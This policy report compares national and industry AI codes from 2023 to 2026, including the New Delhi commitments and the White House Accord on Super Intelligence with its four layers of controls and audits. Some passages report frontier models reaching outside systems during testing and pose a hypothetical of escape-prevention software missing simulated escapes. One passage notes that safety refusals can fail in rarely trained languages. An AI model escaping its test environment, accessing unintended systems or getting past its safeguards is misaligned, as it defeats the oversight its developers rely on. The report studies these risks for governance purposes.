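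The Canadian government asks more of firms whose systems are widely available, as Clodman (2023) notes in *Canada releases voluntary generative AI Code*. The extra measures in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023) include third-party audits before release, a free way to detect content the system has generated, and published information on the system's capabilities and limitations. The request for audits was unusually firm for 2023. Signatories that manage any advanced generative system, widely available or not, must clearly identify it as AI if people could mistake it for a human.

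Canada intended the code as a temporary measure until the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act became law. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued ahead of the 2025 election, according to the law firm MLT Aikins' briefing *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*, but the code is still in place. An update to Werner's *Canadian Organizations Sign On to Voluntary AI Code of Conduct* (2024) reports that more than 55 organisations had signed the code by mid-2025.

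Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) issued the AI Guidelines for Business on 19 April 2024, combining older guidance in one document. The guidelines have no signatories. The law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025) lists revisions in November 2024 and March 2025, and the ministries published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026.

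The main part of Japan's AI Guidelines for Business describes the society Japan wants AI to support and what businesses should do to help, and the appendix explains how to do it, according to MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026). The ministries distinguish between developers, providers and business users. If a bank buys a chatbot from a software firm that built it on another company's model, the bank is the business user, the software firm is the provider and the model's maker is the developer. All three should follow ten principles, which *AI Business Operator Guidelines (METI / MIC)* lists as human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education, fair competition and innovation. For the most advanced systems, the ministries also point developers to the G7's Hiroshima code.

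The frequent revisions help keep the guidelines current. But because nobody signs them, outsiders have no list of companies to check.

### The Seoul AI Business Pledge

On 22 May 2024, fourteen companies adopted a second pledge in Seoul, a day after sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Eight of the fourteen had also agreed to those commitments. Six of the fourteen were South Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. Cisco became the fifteenth company to join the pledge that August.

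The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), available in The World and Japan Database, has three priorities: responsible development, innovation and fair access to the benefits of AI. Under the first, companies promise risk management policies for identifying weaknesses, using internal test results and responding to safety incidents. They need only "consider" the results of outside evaluations, such as those by an AI safety institute, where appropriate. They also promise to work on watermarking and measures against AI-generated disinformation.

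The other two priorities have little to do with safety. Companies promise to work with start-ups, train professionals and launch AI services that make daily life easier, especially for socially vulnerable people. The pledge is so broad that Anthropic lists its partnership with CodePath only under this pledge. The partnership gives more than 20,000 American computing students access to Anthropic's tools.

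Signatories of the business pledge also "recognize" the frontier commitments and say they will work to ensure responsible development in line with them. Kakao and SK Telecom did not sign the frontier commitments, so this is the closest they came to joining them. This wording does not seem to oblige signatories to set risk thresholds or publish a safety framework by the frontier commitments' deadline. The business pledge has no deadline or reporting requirement. South Korea has since passed a binding AI Basic Act.

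### Singapore and Australia

Singapore has issued a series of voluntary frameworks, starting with one for traditional AI in 2020. Its May 2024 framework for generative AI covers nine areas, including incident reporting, testing, security and ways of showing where content came from. The latest framework concerns AI agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, developed it, and the minister Josephine Teo launched it at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

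The agent framework is for any organisation that deploys agents in Singapore, whether it builds or buys them. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises its four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place, and help users act responsibly. For example, a shop that uses an agent to issue refunds might cap the amount the agent can pay, require a named employee to approve anything larger, test the agent before launch, and tell customers what it can do.

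The approval step is weaker than it looks. IMDA warns of automation bias, in which people trust a system too much because it has worked reliably before, as Fintech News Singapore reports. After several hundred correct refunds, the employee might approve the next one without reading it. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, so the shop could still lose money by ignoring it.

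Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard*, written for all Australian organisations, on 5 September 2024. It contains ten "guardrails", which cover matters such as testing, human control, record-keeping and telling people when they are dealing with AI. According to the department's *The legal landscape for AI in Australia*, the standard created no new legal duties and aimed to help organisations stay within existing laws and community expectations.

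The standard lasted little more than a year. On 21 October 2025 Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published simpler guidance for industry, *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which reduced the ten guardrails to six practices. The department now marks the standard as no longer in use and refers readers to the National AI Centre's Essential AI Practices. A company that announced in early 2025 that it followed the standard was therefore citing an obsolete document within months. In *Australia launches new AI guidance*, the law firm White & Case found the early replacement somewhat surprising and thought it raised questions about the mandatory guardrails the government had been planning.

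### Codes for everyday harms

| Document | Mainly for | Typical concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | Developers and managers of generative AI | Bias, misuse, undisclosed AI content |
| Japan's guidelines | Businesses that develop, provide or use AI | Fairness, privacy, transparency |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | Large technology and telecoms companies | Disinformation, unequal access |
| Singapore's agent framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Exposure of sensitive data, unauthorised actions, too much trust |
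| Australia's standard | All Australian organisations | Accountability, human control, informing users |

None of these documents sets a threshold of severe risk at which a developer would have to stop. That is reasonable for most of their readers. A bank that rents a chatbot, for example, doesn't hold the model weights and can't easily test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. But it can check whether the chatbot treats customers unfairly or reveals their data, and those problems are far more likely to arise in its daily work.

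The omission matters more for the companies that build the models. Canada's code and the Seoul pledge both cover developers, and Canada asks them to assess malicious use, but neither government linked release decisions to dangerous test results. Counting national codes therefore exaggerates how many countries have asked developers to limit severe risks.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley in 2023. On 19 February its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture* (2026), a note by the consultancy The Asia Group, names 11 signatories: seven foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four Indian developers (BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket). It does not mention Mistral, xAI or any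 Chinese developer, although Mistral's chief executive gave a keynote at the summit.

ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026), a report by the news agency PTI, gives the most detailed account of the wording. The companies made two commitments.

The first is to improve understanding of how people use AI in the economy. Each company will publish "statistical insights derived from anonymised, aggregated and taxonomized usage data" by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. These are figures on conversations, grouped by category, that don't identify users. A company can publish them itself or contribute to an international project. The figures are meant to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and education.

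The second is to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings. Companies will evaluate their systems on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and may choose which systems to test and which tools and benchmarks to use. They will also work with local organisations to develop and apply tests for under-represented languages. The Indian IT ministry expects companies and governments to collaborate on datasets and benchmarks for this testing, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

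The commitment on usage data is the easier to check, because it has a deadline and a public result. But a company could satisfy it with one chart showing what share of its users' conversations concern programming, and a labour ministry would learn very little from that. To be useful for policy, the figures would need to show which occupations use AI, in which countries, and whether people use it to do tasks faster or to hand them over entirely.

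Comparing companies will be difficult too. One aim of the commitment is to allow meaningful comparison over time, but the wording PTI reported contains no common set of categories, so one company could classify a conversation as "education" that another would classify as "writing". Developers of open-weight models also can't see how people use copies on their own computers, so their statistics will miss some of the use that matters most in countries where people rely on free models.

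Each company decides how many models and languages to test. A company that tested a single model in Hindi and Swahili could claim to have evaluated a subset of languages, and so to have met the same commitment as one that tested every model in 40 languages. The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework, where nobody verifies the answers.

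### How Anthropic has followed up

Anthropic's July 2026 overview of its voluntary commitments cites the company's Economic Index as progress on the usage commitment. The index analyses millions of anonymised conversations with Claude to show how people use AI at work. By then, Anthropic had published six editions and was releasing the underlying dataset. In June 2026 it also announced $200 million for a fund to support research on AI's economic effects.

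This is far more than the commitment requires. But Anthropic launched the index in February 2025, a year before it signed, so the pledge probably had little to do with it. In the terms Downs and colleagues used for treaties, the promise was shallow for Anthropic because it required little change from what the company was already doing. It may be deeper for a company that has never published such data.

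Anthropic says it publishes multilingual test results with its models and increasingly uses questions written by native speakers rather than translated from English. It also says it works with local researchers on under-represented languages, but does not name the languages in the overview. During the summit, it announced work on locally relevant evaluations with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI, according to The Asia Group.

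Anthropic's overview also shows how narrow the New Delhi commitments are. The company connects them only to its economic research and its work on access and languages, and refers to the Seoul commitments and the Hiroshima code for its policies on catastrophic risk.

### The New Delhi Declaration

Governments adopted a separate text at the summit, the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact. It had the support of 88 countries and international organisations when it was released on 21 February. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala soon joined, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). These additions are one reason reports give different totals. The list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

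The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine have all endorsed it. Only ten countries and the EU had agreed to the Seoul Declaration, which China did not sign. The 2025 Paris summit had attracted about 60 endorsements.

The declaration has seven themes, which the Indian government calls chakras: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth and social good. Most come with a new platform or set of principles. For example, the Global AI Impact Commons is a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy, and the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI promotes affordable access to basic AI resources.

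Governments promised very little by endorsing the text, which is about two pages long and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. They mostly "take note of" or "recognize" the new initiatives. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, they recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. The passage also introduces a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt.

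The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Evaluators could still use the Trusted AI Commons to share tests for dangerous capabilities, but no government agreed to contribute tests or to ask its companies to run them.

The declaration's modest content helps explain its long list of signatories. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, used his speech to reject centralised oversight of AI, as Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. The United States could endorse the declaration without contradicting him because the text respects national sovereignty and creates no body with power over anyone.

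### India's own guidelines

India's domestic policy is similarly light. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines, which have seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". The ministry concluded that India did not need a separate AI law for now. It preferred to apply existing laws, encourage voluntary measures by industry and set up new bodies to coordinate policy and study risks.

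The guidelines list loss of control as a risk of AI, alongside malicious use, bias and threats to national security. Three months later, the same ministry announced a frontier pledge that mentioned none of these risks.

### How a frontier pledge could leave out severe risk

The term "frontier AI" determined which models the companies' Seoul promises covered, whereas "frontier" in New Delhi mainly described the companies themselves. A pledge defined by who signs it can cover any subject, including language tests and employment statistics.

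The host country also sets each summit's agenda. Carnegie Endowment's *From Safety to Impact* (2026) describes how the summits' focus moved from existential risk at Bletchley to company safety commitments in Seoul, a broader public-interest agenda in Paris, and adoption and development in New Delhi. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), another consultancy note, says that safety was not a core theme in New Delhi and that Indian officials were trying to present a broader view of AI governance.

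An earlier pledge could also seem to cover severe risks already. All seven foreign companies named by The Asia Group had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in 2024, and nothing they agreed in New Delhi cancelled them. The four Indian companies had not signed at Seoul, so the New Delhi text was an obvious opportunity to get them to make commitments on severe risks. None of the four is among the world's leading developers, but Sarvam launched a model with 105 billion parameters at the summit, and the lack of such commitments will matter more if Indian models catch up.

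### The case for putting access first

India's government presented its choice of subjects as a correction. Vaishnaw said the commitments put India at the forefront of a perspective on AI governance led by the Global South, or developing countries. For many of these countries, the most immediate problem with AI is having too little of it. Nolan reports that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. In the declaration, governments describe affordable access to AI resources as critical if all countries are to develop and use AI for their own citizens.

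Language is also a barrier. An AI health adviser or tutor that works well only in English is of little use to someone who speaks only Santali or Hausa, and a developer that tests mainly in English may not notice the problem. Jobs are a particular concern in India because of its large technology services industry. The government's Press Information Bureau says AI could create millions of jobs there, and that India is supporting 500 doctoral students, 5,000 postgraduates and 8,000 undergraduates in AI research and training. Better data on how people use AI would help officials judge whether job growth on that scale is realistic.

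Testing in more languages can also improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that was rare in its training data. Anthropic says it wants to assess both performance and safety in realistic local settings. The New Delhi commitments could reduce misuse if the other signatories did the same, but a company can keep the testing commitment by checking only whether its model answers ordinary questions well.

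These are good reasons to include access, jobs and languages in an international pledge, but weaker reasons to leave out severe risks. The Seoul AI Business Pledge covered safety testing and fair access in a short text, so one pledge can address both. An engineered epidemic or an attack on critical infrastructure could also do great harm in poorer countries, which often have fewer resources to respond.

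### The charge that safety was dropped

Critics at the summit focused on this omission. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, told Fortune that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that the official outcome left these risks out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive. He thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would be a first step towards binding international agreements.

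Russell's hope seems optimistic for these promises. A treaty on usage statistics would not make a dangerous model safer, and companies learn little about testing for severe risks by publishing data on who uses their chatbots. A more plausible benefit is that Indian developers have now joined a pledge alongside the world's largest AI companies and might join a stricter one later.

Brakel's criticism fits the official texts, but the summit did not ignore safety. Vaishnaw said in his opening speech that countries had to find ways to reduce AI's risks together. Fifteen research institutions from India, Africa, Latin America and elsewhere also launched a Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which plans safety research suited to developing countries. Neither the speech nor the network placed any obligation on the companies that signed.

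India was in a better position than most countries to ask companies for more. Anthropic said at the time that India had become its second-largest market, and the government expected more than $200 billion in AI and technology investment over two years, so the companies had strong commercial reasons to please their host. India could have asked them to reaffirm the Seoul commitments or report on how well they had kept them, and neither would have been much of a burden.

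Such a request would also have been timely. On 24 February, three days after the declaration came out, Anthropic released a version of its safety policy that dropped its promise to pause. Anthropic may well have released it even if the companies had just renewed their Seoul promises in New Delhi, but it would then have had to explain how the new policy was consistent with those promises.

Human rights groups had a different complaint. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections" and said that AI in India contributes to mass surveillance. Neither the New Delhi commitments nor the Seoul safety pledge was designed to address how governments use AI, so putting severe risks back on the agenda would not resolve this complaint.

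Calls for India to play a stronger role in AI safety continued after the summit. In September 2026, *The door is open*, an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to shape global AI safety through legislation, which the IT ministry had considered unnecessary less than a year earlier.

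## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 2026

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to put controls on their frontier models, to have both insiders and outsiders check those controls, and to make a committee of directors responsible for fixing any problems. The accord is almost entirely about severe risks, which the pledge that companies made in New Delhi in February 2026 left out. The text has fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP.

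### The pre-release review of June 2026

The Trump administration had already set up a separate scheme in which the government examines models itself. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of models before release.

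A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides with the help of classified tests of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

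The 30 days end when the partners get the model. If they get it two weeks before the public, the government could have it for as long as 44 days before public release. But "up to" sets no minimum, so a single day would also fit the wording. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

The review is narrow because a model is "covered" only on the basis of its hacking ability. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order also bars using this part to create any compulsory licence or approval, so developers can decline the review.

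Officials had finalised the terms by early August but did not publish them. In September, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that Congress needed to see the framework while it worked on its own rules, and that the public had to be able to oversee a government that reviews AI models. There is a good case for keeping the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. The case is weaker for hiding how long officials keep a model or who receives the results.

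Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during testing. A review just before release would come too late to prevent such incidents, so it made sense for the next agreement to start at the training stage.

### A text drafted by a signatory

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a conversation he had with Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before the signing. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and sent round a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Huang and administration officials helped shape the wording.

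The process took about a week, compared with nine months for the EU's code, which Meta had refused to sign. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before.

### The four layers

The signed document has the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and fills two pages, one of them for signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

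1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend), during both training and deployment. They cover "areas like" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
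3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams running the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It also makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company has software meant to stop a model from leaving its test environment. The internal team simulates 50 escapes, and the software misses ten. An outside evaluator then tries its own methods and finds another weakness. The directors on the committee receive both results and must ensure that the engineers fix the software.

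The first layer is stronger than its counterpart in the 2023 White House commitments, which promised red-teaming only for major public releases. The accord applies during training, so it also covers models that companies never release. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the wording on hacking to the summer's disclosures.

A basic weakness of the second and third layers is that the company decides what its controls are intended to do, and the accord doesn't require the auditor to judge whether those controls are good enough. If a company designs a filter to block only the most obvious requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter does that, an auditor could truthfully report that the control works as intended.

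The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices as models improve. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but said they would take the steps whether or not the law required them.

### The resemblance to banks

The four layers closely resemble how large banks manage risk. Bankers often describe their internal controls as three lines of defence. The staff who trade or lend are responsible for staying within set limits, separate risk and compliance teams watch them, and internal auditors check both groups. An outside firm audits the accounts, and a committee of independent directors hears from both sets of auditors.

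| The accord | Rough equivalent at a bank |
|---|---|
| Controls on models in training and deployment | Limits on trading and lending |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Risk, compliance and internal audit teams |
| External auditor or evaluator | External auditor |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee |

Both arrangements are meant to stop people from being the only judges of their own work. They also let someone who finds a fault reach the directors without relying on the manager who caused it. According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face incident. A checking team that reported to the board might have got the directors to consider those concerns, though directors can ignore warnings too.

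In finance, the system works largely because of checks from outside the company. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The law requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have an audit committee of independent directors, and it bars their auditors from selling them many kinds of consulting. Regulators inspect the audit firms, and investors can read the auditor's opinion. An executive who knowingly certifies a false financial report can go to prison.

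Financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply. When they examine a large company's controls, they assess whether the controls are well designed and whether staff follow them. AI has no equivalent standards accepted across the industry, so even a conscientious auditor would have to rely heavily on the company's own rules or on personal judgement.

### Who signed, and who did not

President Trump signed the accord with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. The White House's December list has SpaceX in place of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. The change may affect the fourth layer, since the independent directors would presumably have to come from SpaceX's board, which also oversees the company's rocket and satellite businesses.

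All six companies had already signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments made in Seoul. Some will probably have to change more than others to keep the new promises. Anthropic's policy already provides for outside reviews and reports to its board, while xAI's framework is far less developed.

It is unclear why Microsoft and Amazon are missing from the accord. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch, as Stan reports, so the White House had not left them out of the discussion. The two companies probably didn't find the terms too strict, because both have signed the EU's code, which is far more demanding. Their large cloud computing businesses don't explain it, since both also build models, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, is also in the accord. They may have wanted more than a few days to study the draft, but the White House still listed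 only the original six companies when deadlines were agreed in December.

### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The administration calls the resulting task force the Super Intelligence Force. It had adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

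Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the financial model well. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a former Uber executive; Scott Kupor, previously of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

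The September text had no timetable. On 3 December, after the task force met the six companies, the White House published dates. Stan lists what each company has agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026: form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027: have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

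These dates make compliance with the accord much easier to check. The White House never set deadlines for the 2023 commitments or appointed anyone to follow up on them, but it did both for the accord within about ten weeks of the signing. The companies still have no legal duty to comply, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

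The steps are also in an awkward order. Under the accord, each company should hire its auditor a month before it needs any minimum standards, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work.

The roadmap is the only item that the companies specifically promised to announce. Outsiders will know in January whether six roadmaps exist, but may have to rely on the companies or the task force to learn whether the safety teams and auditors are in place. The board meeting is the weakest commitment, because a company that tries to hold one and fails has still kept its word. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline, so the directors could meet in January without audit results to discuss.

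### What the accord leaves open

The accord is silent or vague on five points that would largely decide how much it achieves.

- It has no risk thresholds. Companies must monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but the text sets no level at which a danger becomes too great, and doesn't ask companies to set their own.
- It has no halt clause. Companies promise to fix problems, but with no deadline and no duty to stop in the meantime. The company whose software missed ten of the 50 escapes could go on training its model during the repairs.
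- It says little about who may audit. The auditor must be independent, but the text doesn't define independence, required skills or how much access the auditor should get. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from Enron. Anthropic's own policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, so a basic rule would not have been hard to write.
- It doesn't require anyone to publish the findings. The signatories say that the four layers will give customers and the public confidence, yet the reports go to the board committee. The text doesn't promise a copy to the government either.
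- It has no penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

A signatory could still get into legal trouble for lying. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business claims, so the Federal Trade Commission might be able to act against a company that advertised an audit that never took place. The agency would have a much weaker case against a company that did a poor audit and said nothing publicly about it.

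### Can companies police themselves?

Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that companies understood they had to do it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms less flatteringly as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

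One argument for self-policing is that only the developers understand their models well enough to assess them. Trump said it was very hard for anyone to come in and examine such complex systems. This is partly true, since a company's engineers know far more about its models than a newly hired inspector does. But the accord's third layer also depends on outsiders assessing the models, and if they can do that, a government could require the same assessment by law.

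Johnson made a different argument, that technology moves too fast for legislation. He said that advances in AI had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House task force report, and that consensus had been hard to reach. Like Rishi Sunak's case for waiting in 2023, this argument is stronger against detailed technical rules than against basic duties, and the accord's four layers mention no particular test or technique.

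Other supporters see the accord as a sensible first step. Writing for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineer at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the accord is an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. Zuckerberg presented it as a start and not as the only thing the industry would ever do.

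Companies sometimes hold back without being forced to. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. The accord would not have required either decision, so they are evidence for OpenAI's judgement that week, not for the agreement.

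Critics mostly object that the companies keep control of every important choice. Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. His objection is persuasive because it applies to the auditor's question as well as to the missing thresholds. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and expected their consequences to grow as models improve.

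Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers, which he says harms the American public. Auditors alone can't remove the pressure to release first. A board that learns of a flaw still has to consider what the company would lose by delaying, including the chance that a rival will release first, and the accord doesn't reduce that loss. Amodei, who signed the accord, said the same day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Members of Congress have since proposed binding rules for frontier AI.

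Courts may pressure the companies sooner than Congress does. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. In such cases, a thorough audit report might help a company prove that it had taken care, but it might also help a plaintiff prove that the company had known about a fault and failed to fix it. Companies therefore have a reason to commission good audits and a reason to keep the results private.

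## What the documents share and where they differ

Five of the six companies that signed the September 2026 accord had also signed the 2023 White House commitments. Of the 11 kinds of promise compared below, however, only testing before release appears in both texts. The accord did not cancel the earlier commitments, so companies that signed both have made the promises in both.

### Eleven clauses in seven texts

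All seven texts are voluntary, so "required" in the table means required of a company that has adopted the text.

- **Required:** the text commits companies to the practice, specifically enough that doing nothing would break the promise.
- **Encouraged:** the text only recommends the practice, mentions it in general terms or as an example, or attaches a condition such as "as appropriate".
- **Absent:** the text doesn't ask for the practice, even if a separate law or a company's own policy does.

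If a text covers the same practice twice, the more detailed passage decides the mark.

| Clause | White House 2023 | Hiroshima 2023 | Seoul 2024 | China 2025 | EU code 2025 | New Delhi 2026 | Accord 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Required | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Required |
| Outside testing | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
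| Security of weights | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Risk thresholds | Absent | Absent | Required | Encouraged | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Halt clause | Absent | Encouraged | Required | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
| Public reporting | Required | Encouraged | Required | Required | Encouraged | Absent | Absent |
| Incident reporting | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent | Required | Absent | Absent |
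| Labelling of AI content | Required | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Board oversight | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Required |
| External audit | Absent | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Encouraged | Absent | Required |
| Sharing of benefits | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged | Absent | Required | Absent |

Public reporting here means publishing information about a model's abilities, limits or safety. Incident reporting means telling someone outside the company about accidents, misuse or attempts to get around safeguards.

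### The doubtful cells

In the table, no entry for the Hiroshima code is marked higher than "encouraged", because the G7 was addressing developers who had made no commitments to it. But several of the code's headings are worded firmly enough that another reader might mark them as required.

The accord's wording is ambiguous in a different way. Mascellino summarises the four layers as controls that companies "should" establish, while Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes the document as mandating them. The layers count as required here because the companies signed the text and agreed to carry out the steps whether or not they became law. The accord doesn't mention a test before release, but companies must monitor their models' capabilities during training, which they can hardly do without testing. Outside testing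 counts as absent because the outside evaluator assesses whether the company's controls work, which is possible without measuring what the model could do if those controls failed.

The Seoul cells that are hardest to classify depend on one sentence, in which signatories affirmed a list of existing best practices. The list includes external red-teaming and ways to identify AI-generated audio and images. "Encouraged" seems closer than "required" for both, although the sentence would require them if taken literally. The numbered commitments let a company explain that no outsiders take part, and the pledge gives no further detail on labelling. It mentions the security of weights mainly as an example of a safeguard.

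Several clauses in China's text come close to the commitments compared here but don't fully match them. In CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), companies promise to "identify and report" weaknesses in their infrastructure, without specifying to whom. They also promise access controls for business secrets, which could protect model weights in practice, although the clause is about data. Risk baselines count as encouraged because a company could call almost any internal standard a baseline.

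The EU code requires more reporting than any other text, but most of it goes to the AI Office. Signatories need to publish only a summary of their frameworks, and only in some cases. They must also assign responsibility for overseeing risk, for example to a board committee. Outside assurance is optional.

The third-party oversight in the White House commitments consists of outsiders testing models and reporting flaws, so it doesn't count as an external audit in this report.

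Sharing benefits is marked as required for New Delhi because companies promised to publish figures on AI use and to test their systems in more languages, though neither promise spreads the benefits of AI directly. Nolan describes the two promises under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", but LatestLY's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* quotes the Indian minister calling them "a shared commitment for inclusive and shared AI". The minister's description fits better, because neither promise requires a company to look for dangerous abilities.

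### Common promises and rare ones

Testing before release is the most widely shared promise. Six of the seven texts include it, five of them as a requirement. Public reporting and sharing benefits are the next most common, each appearing in five texts. Most of the promises on benefits are very general, and only the one in the New Delhi text is specific enough that a company could break it.

Four documents cover outside testing, the security of model weights and incident reporting. Only the White House commitments and the EU code require outside testing and weight security. Only the EU code requires incident reports, and it sets deadlines for them.

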